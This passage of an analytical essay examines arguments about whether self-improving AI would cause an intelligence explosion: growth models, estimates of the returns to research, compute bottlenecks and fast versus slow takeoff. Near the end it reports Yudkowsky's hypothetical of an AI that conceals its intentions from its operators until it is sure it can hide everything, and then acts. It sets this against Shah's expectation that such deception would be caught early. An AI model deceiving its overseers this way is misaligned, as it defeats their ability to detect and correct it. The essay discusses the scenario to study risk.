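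In the symposium, Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately creating a defeater, a greater-than-human "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from building other such AIs until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would build a more intelligent ordinary AI before the nanny was ready. People may still stop superintelligence, but whether they do depends on politics and on the motives of future systems, which we can't predict from an argument about intelligence.

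### Will it come quickly?

Proportional gains don't have to be fast. Chalmers expects superintelligence soon after AI passes the human level because he also assumes that such systems will run on much faster hardware than ours.

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. Extra speed lets a mind do the same thinking in less time, but does not necessarily give it the thoughts that a more intelligent mind would have. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other.

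He gives an example that combines them. A machine takes two years, as it experiences time, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Intelligence would increase a hundredfold after 49 such generations, and the table shows how long they would take.

| Speed | Time for 49 generations |
| --- | --- |
| No change in speed | 98 years |
| Doubles each generation, but no generation takes less than a month | About 7.5 years |
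| Doubles each generation without limit | Just under 4 years |

The machines become equally intelligent in all three cases. Faster thinking alone shortens the takeoff from a human lifetime to a few years.

Who would notice the change depends on what speeds up. Hutter distinguishes "insiders", software minds that take part in the explosion, from outside observers. If everything in a simulated world ran a thousand times as fast, including the minds and their clocks, the insiders would notice nothing. If only the minds sped up, their surroundings would seem to them much slower. Chalmers agrees that insiders might not detect a completely uniform speed-up, but expects them to find slower processes to compare themselves with and to notice improvements in how they think. He expects outsiders to see some effects too, but probably not the whole process.

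He also agreed with Hutter that it is hard to distinguish speed from intelligence. An outsider who received a century's worth of good research in a week might not be able to tell whether it came from a brilliant mind or a very fast ordinary one.

A mind that thinks faster than a person's would still have to wait for experiments and other slow events. A researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would experience a three-month experiment as 250 years. Thorstad makes the objection more generally, arguing that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and he thinks it implausible that they would all suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

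The best reply is that such a limit caps the pace of progress without stopping it. Research at ten times the present pace would easily be fast enough to meet Chalmers's standard of "soon after".

Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, modelled the effect of slow tests in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). His simulated agents make progress by choosing hypotheses to test. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of a productive test is

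β + (1 − β)r

When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19%, so the more intelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, up to a limit of nine, the ratio of the two β values. In simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time to finish a problem with slow tests, compared with 9.4 for a problem whose tests took a hundredth as long, though the two problems also differed in other ways.

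The ninefold cap is less convincing than the delay from slow tests, because Luuk's agents can't invent a better hypothesis, design a quicker test or replace an experiment with a calculation, which are among the main things people would expect a superintelligence to do. Luuk also accepts that his bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is largely digital, so AI might improve itself quickly and still take years to develop new medicines or machines.

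Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is strongest against forecasts of a takeoff within months. He cites a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Chalmers's argument requires much slower growth. A hundredfold increase over thirty years takes a constant growth rate of about 17% a year. By comparison, a quantity that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, grows by 41% a year.

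Thorstad would object that growth in hardware doesn't produce equal growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Chess is a poor example, because its ratings are logarithmic. But he also complains that nobody has defined intelligence in a way that gives such multiples a clear meaning, and this objection applies equally to "100 times human intelligence".

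Hanson made the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's timescale made his conclusion too weak to be significant. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so Hanson expected people to reach superintelligence eventually anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

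### An order of events and no date

Good gave dates, but they weren't part of his argument. In the essay about the lizard he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky used hardware trends in a 1996 article to predict a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

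These forecasters accepted much the same argument, but their dates differed by more than a century. Most of the argument consists of conditional claims about how soon one event would follow another. Only the claim that human-level AI will arrive within centuries gives a range of dates, and the arguments from brains and evolution are far too general to narrow that range.

The argument doesn't determine how long the gap is either, because proportionality holds equally well however long each generation takes. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes about four years when a generation takes a month, 49 years when it takes a year and 245 years when it takes five.

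Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could design better systems. Good's 1959 version required only a machine that was "good enough". If the first system were excellent at AI research but poor at most other things, later systems could pass human level and reach superintelligence within the same few generations. Human-level AI would then be a brief stage in the middle of the explosion, and people who waited for it would have little or no warning of superintelligence.

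## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

Chalmers's argument works only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for comparing these two effects in 1995, long before anyone applied it to self-improving AI. By then, growth in the American economy had stayed roughly steady for decades even though the number of researchers had risen enormously.

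### From Jones's equation to a condition for acceleration

Jones's equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more progress, because some of them chase the same ideas. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

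growth rate of A = δL^λ/A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β.

Now let AI do the research. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the compute available for running them. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

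With C fixed, this is again the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth keeps speeding up if p is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β.

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency/growth rate of research labour

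The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When labour grows exponentially, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Both p and r exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, then p = 1.2 and r = 1.4, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. If β is 0.9 instead, then p = 0.8 and r = 0.78, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

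The parameter r is useful because people can estimate it from research by humans, before AI does any. But as Ord points out, the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

### Ideas get harder to find, but are the returns above one?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart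 disease. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

This is strong evidence that β is above 0, so a fixed number of human researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. It doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8%. Bloom and colleagues did not calculate the ratio of these rates, but their figures give an r of about 5. Returns were still high even though ideas about chips became much harder to find. Growth did not explode because denser chips did not automatically supply more chip designers.

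Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold for acceleration with a toy model. A computer runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the computer can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

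In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson take five estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later Epoch AI estimate for language models. The last two columns of the table apply the formula, assuming that compute and r stay fixed and that the first doubling takes 30 days. Eth and Davidson guess that fully automated research might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

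| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Infinite after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | Never |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 | 491 days |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 | 167 days |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 | 131 days |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.72 | 108 days |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 | 0.61 | 77 days |

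Real loops take time, so the infinities would not occur, but the table shows how sensitive the pace is to r. Even a fizzle could begin with rapid progress. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before it noticeably slows. They compare this very roughly to the current rate of improvement, including gains from more and better hardware.

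Five of the six central estimates of r are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range is 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This is not independent confirmation, because their report draws heavily on the same Epoch AI work as Eth and Davidson's.

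Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition also concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers in the model depends on the compute needed to run one. A more serious problem is that human researchers had more and more compute for their experiments over these years, so attributing all the progress to the researchers overstates the returns to their labour.

### When part of the work can't speed up

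So far AI has supplied all the research labour, and research has needed nothing else. But even if AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, the remaining 10% limits the speed-up to tenfold, as Thorstad pointed out. In general, if AI does a share f of a project s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s)

With f = 0.9, AI that works ten times as fast as people makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and AI that works a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast.

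In the growth model, a fixed bottleneck that limits research to ten times its old pace produces only a temporary burst of progress. Once research reaches that limit, better AI no longer adds to research effort, and the growth rate starts falling as ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth rate returns to its starting value once efficiency has risen 100-fold, because 100^0.5 = 10.

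The share of the work that AI can't do may shrink, though. If AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 95%, the limit on the speedup rises from tenfold to twentyfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks.

Experiments might not speed up even if the rest of AI research does. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and that takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. A thousand times as many AI researchers could propose a thousand times as many ideas, but they would have the same chips to test them on.

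Better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps less if the important experiments are close in size to the best current models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms raise the power of the experiments and of the leading models equally. A company with enough compute for three near-frontier experiments before an improvement would still have enough for only three after it.

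### Two answers from the same data

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1 they are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each case:

- If σ is above 1, compute is not a lasting bottleneck and the condition is still λ > β.
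- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed β. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be below 0, so that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a β below 0 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

The estimate of σ is based on how AI companies respond to prices. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

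When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments that a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

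The two versions disagree because the prices they use moved in opposite directions. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, so companies seem to have been replacing labour with compute. But the leading models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

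The frontier version seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a 2024 press report about OpenAI and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit they report is weak support for this version. The raw-compute version has slightly better data, but its answer changed when training compute was added to the regression, which should not have happened. Neither estimate is reliable enough to rule an explosion in or out.

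If σ is below 1, its exact value determines how far research effort can rise before compute stops it. In the invented example below, labour and compute have equal weights and start at the same level, and then labour becomes unlimited.

| σ | Greatest possible rise in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | Unlimited |

Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, a σ of 0.9 normally rules out an explosion. But research effort could still rise several hundredfold before leveling off, and people living through it might not notice for some time that it wasn't an explosion.

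A shortage of training compute could also slow progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. Better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, so if T is stuck at 100, capability can't rise above 10,000.

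Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply to this argument. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their training runs kept getting larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that made better use of the chips they had. We can't tell from the historical record how many such algorithms exist.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

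Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling every bottleneck separately by asking how much research effort actually rises when AI improves. In their calibration, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They get the last number, 6.5, from the slope of models' scores against the logarithm of training compute. The product is therefore above 1 if each point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

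If one turn of the loop triples efficiency, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points. With returns of 1, research effort then has to triple as well, or the next tripling of efficiency will take longer than the last. An increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously, is just enough to triple research effort over 7.1 points.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point adds, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

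The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing AI models, a fourfold gain in labour productivity multiplies research effort by only about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), or 3% per point.

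But 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then to fourfold over the last six. The early points would have added 4% each and the later ones 18%, so the loop would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

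The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it rises tenfold. At that rate, the returns to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they found. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. Their conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

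A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. With their figures, a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%, which raises efficiency again, and so on. These rounds multiply the original gain by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, so an extra 1% of research effort from people would eventually make AI about 2.3% more efficient instead of 1%.

A loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at improving things that are easy to check. In an experiment by METR, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but had roughly stopped making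 progress by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars.

The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving much faster at optimising algorithms than at other economically useful work.

### Would the loop become strong enough?

Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

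In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest and become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. The slower kind of progress determines whether growth accelerates, so Tadepalli calculates returns for each kind and requires both to be above 1.

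The returns for efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. The weighted average is 0.92 in natural-log units, or about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

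For capability, he uses METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and he estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then calculates how much research effort can increase as the share of work left to people shrinks. With his σ of 0.61 between tasks, automating 90% of research raises the limit on research effort 366-fold, compared with tenfold if σ were 0. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

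Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input.

| | Baseline | Middle 95% of simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

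The efficiency estimate depends heavily on which sources we use. One of its four sources is the scale-independent part of Gundlach's result, which gives growth of only 0.09 a year. The returns rise from 1.07 to about 1.24 if we leave that source out and keep half the weight on running costs, and drop to 0.10 if we use it alone.

The capability estimate looks safer, but partly because the baseline choices were favourable. Tadepalli estimated the spread of long tasks from just 15 tasks of more than four hours. Either including tasks of more than one hour or setting σ to 0 cuts the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, and doing both cuts them to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also better defined and easier to score than most real research, so AI that can do an eight-hour METR task may not be able to do every eight-hour research task.

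### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is too weak for an explosion, while about half of Tadepalli's simulations produce one. Their estimates of the returns to research are almost identical, at 1 and 1.07, but they differ in how much of the research they let AI do. Cunningham and colleagues use the help that AI seems to have given so far. At that level, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.5 (2^0.56). Tadepalli calculates the eventual effect if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. Doubling efficiency then doubles research effort, if capability keeps up.

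Both could therefore be right if the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration today but becomes strong enough later. But returns are so close to 1 that even AI that did nearly all the research would only just sustain the acceleration, and a small error in either growth rate could reverse that conclusion.

Both calibrations leave out the money that better AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this reinvestment in a fuller version of their model but not in their calibration, because they expect it to work more slowly. It would make acceleration easier to sustain, but the acceleration would then depend on more chips as well as better software.

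Tadepalli's model also excludes fully automated research, and AI with better judgement than the best human researchers counts only as a more efficient worker. If AI became much better than people at choosing what to work on, his estimate could be too low. It could also be too high, because he leaves out the compute that experiments need. In an alternative that he uses only as the top of a range, research inputs include this compute and grow by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency returns would then be 0.92/1.15, or 0.80, which is too low for an explosion even if no shortage of chips for experiments slows research.

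## Would the change come as a jump or as a gradual acceleration?

If AI does speed up its own development, the change could be a sudden break or a steady quickening that people watch for years. Writers usually call this a choice between a "fast" and a "slow" takeoff, but those words cover four separate questions:

- How long does the passage from human-level AI to far more capable AI take?
- Does progress break with its earlier trend?
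- When does the passage begin?
- Does one project lead it, or do many?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) combines two questions, how abrupt the change is and how widely it is spread. He describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm. But a small group could also lead a smooth acceleration, and a breakthrough could spread to every laboratory within weeks.

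A break with the trend is usually called a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines this as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend predicted. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. In 2007, for example, chess programs made a gain that would have taken just over five years at the old rate.

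Progress can be continuous and still finish within a year. Suppose the change takes ten doublings of some measure of capability, the first doubling takes 50 days, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The ten doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9^10)/0.1 days, or 326 days, and capability rises about a thousandfold. It grows by 1.4% a day at first and 3.6% a day at the end, and anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

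A new method could also bring ten years of progress overnight, after which AI might take another forty years to reach superintelligence.

In the 326-day example, a rival 60 days behind the leader would trail by a factor of about 2.3 at the initial pace and about 7 by the end. A fast transition can therefore give one project a large advantage without a jump.

Another confusion comes from the date people count from. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before superintelligence arrives. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from today. Both statements can be true. If superintelligence arrives in 2050 either way, the gradual route has larger effects in 2045. But someone who expects the gradual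 route may also expect superintelligence in 2070, which could put the large effects later.

### Three ways to measure takeoff

Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. On this scale, the 326-day example is moderate, and so are most takeoffs that people now call slow.

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far above today's rate of roughly 3%.

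A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, explains the test with a simple model in which AI output is added to human output. The table shows two cases, assuming human output grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Result of the test |
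| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 97% of human output | 119% | Slow |
| Tenfold | 12% of human output | 26% | Fast |

AI output grows along a smooth exponential in both rows, so a takeoff can be fast by this test without any discontinuity. The commenter once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and later raised it to 40–50%.

The test also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow institutions would hold output down even if the technology became very good. His example was vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day, while approval and production took far longer. The economy would then never double in four years, even if AI itself improved gradually.

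Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by considering what AI could do instead of what people use it for. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. He gave about a 25% chance that going from 20% to 100% would take less than a year and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten, and warned that these numbers were not robust. He also expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so his takeoff would take longer if measured from when AI could do 20% of AI research.

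Different measures of takeoff speed can give different results for the same scenario. Suppose AI goes from handling 20% of cognitive tasks to handling all of them in three years, and becomes superintelligent a year later. Regulation keeps economic growth at 5% until then, after which output doubles within months. Davidson's measure gives a takeoff of three years, Bostrom's gives a moderate takeoff, and Christiano's gives a fast one.

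### The case for a jump

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is the gap between humans and other apes. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so he infers that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up an enormous range of skills. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. If evolution could produce such a change by chance, AI researchers might find one too.

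Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that things nobody is optimising often change abruptly, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness and should find weaker but still useful systems along the way. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and sharing ideas within groups.

Yudkowsky accepted that evolution selected for something different, but answered that this shows only that AI might develop differently, not that it will develop smoothly. Evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in generality.

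AI in the past few years fits Christiano's reply better than a strict analogy with apes, since developers have been selling broad, useful systems that are much worse than people at many tasks. But Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that such systems might exist for a few years before somebody found a more general design. The ape analogy is weak evidence that a jump is likely, though it is good evidence that one is possible.

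Another argument for a jump is that AI lacks one ingredient that will make everything else work. Yudkowsky compares this to the Wright brothers, who did not first build an aeroplane that flew 80% slower, and to Bitcoin, which had no forerunner with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also says that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shocked specialists because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many separate advances.

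Christiano answered that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. AI Impacts argues more broadly that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. Anyone who expects a large jump from AI therefore needs a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even among simple inventions. AlphaFold 2 is also a weak example for Yudkowsky, because it combines many advances, which is evidence against a single missing ingredient. It better supports the claim that one laboratory can get well ahead.

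A related argument places the jump at universality, the point where a system can keep learning until it masters almost anything. Christiano expected developers to want universality so much that they would accept slow or expensive systems to get it, so it would first appear in systems too weak to transform the world. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but pointed out that this didn't settle how long such a system would stay weak once its developers gave it a hundred times the compute.

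That reply depends on there being unused compute. If somebody finds a much better method when chips are already plentiful, they can immediately train a larger system, run it faster and make many copies. AI Impacts thinks the argument about copies is confused. A company that releases a slightly better audio player can also copy it to millions of machines at once, but each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good, so mass copying can make an existing jump larger but can't create one.

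The effect of scaling up a single system depends on how much of the developer's compute it already uses. If a promising experiment uses 1% of a company's chips, the company could give it a hundred times more compute almost at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so this increase would equal two years of progress. If the experiment already uses a third of the chips, the company can only triple its compute, which is equal to about six months of progress. Heavy spending on the best current methods therefore leaves less room for such a jump, unless a new method first succeeds in a small experiment.

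Yudkowsky's remaining argument is about the threshold at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to nuclear fission. If each fission sets off an average of 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without outside help.

The difference takes many generations to show. The table starts with a million fissions in one generation.

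| Fissions set off by each fission | After 100 generations | After 10,000 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 905,000 | 45 |
| 1.001 | 1,105,000 | 22 billion |

Ten thousand generations take 100 seconds if each lasts a hundredth of a second, and 833 years if each lasts a month. Crossing the threshold leads to a sudden change only if each round of improvement is very short or the feedback quickly rises far above the threshold.

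Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when doubling in a year would be enough. After AI doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Research would then go from twice to eight times its old pace in nine months without a jump.

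He did allow for one route to a sudden takeoff. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then started, the gains they had missed would all come at once.

### Sudden effects from gradual progress

Yudkowsky also argues that smooth progress in ability can have abrupt consequences. His example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it could hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. A slightly better AI, certain that it could hide everything, would act, and the operators would see good behaviour followed by disaster.

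In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the AI safety researcher expected that in a gradual takeoff AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they failed catastrophically, and that developers would learn from those failures. He would be very surprised if an AI deceived people well enough to cause human extinction when nobody had caught an earlier system trying to deceive people.

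Yudkowsky and Shah disagree about how people would interpret the early signs. Yudkowsky predicted that operators would be pleased when an AI learned to avoid actions they disliked, and would miss the possibility that it was avoiding detection. Shah expected people to investigate if an AI withheld obviously relevant information. A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to notice the problem, but only if weaker systems show it.

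Whether the change is sudden or gradual affects how people should prepare for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that someone who expects a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and more about being able to influence governments and companies as the technology arrives.

### The case for gradual change

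Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. The world should therefore already be changing very quickly by the time the more capable AI appears.

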